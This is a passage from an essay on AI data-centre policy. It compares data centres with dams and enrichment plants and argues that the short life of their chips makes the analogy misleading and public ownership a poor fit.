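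The comparison also holds for dispersal, which helped decide where the enrichment plants went. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns of the planning problem that would arise if much of an economy depended on a few dozen very large campuses.

The analogy is most misleading when it implies that a country can build its capacity once and then rely on it. Suppose computers account for $30 billion of a $45 billion campus and last five years. Keeping the campus up to date then costs $6 billion a year, most of it for chips that few countries can make. A country under embargo could run an old dam for decades, but its data centres would fall further behind its rivals' every year. Measuring data centres in gigawatts, as planners once measured power generation, leaves out this need for continual replacement.

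Public ownership is also a poor fit. Governments built dams and power lines partly because private investors would not take the risk, whereas investors today are taking much of it. Public money is safer in infrastructure that would have other uses if AI demand fell short of expectations, such as transmission lines and substations.
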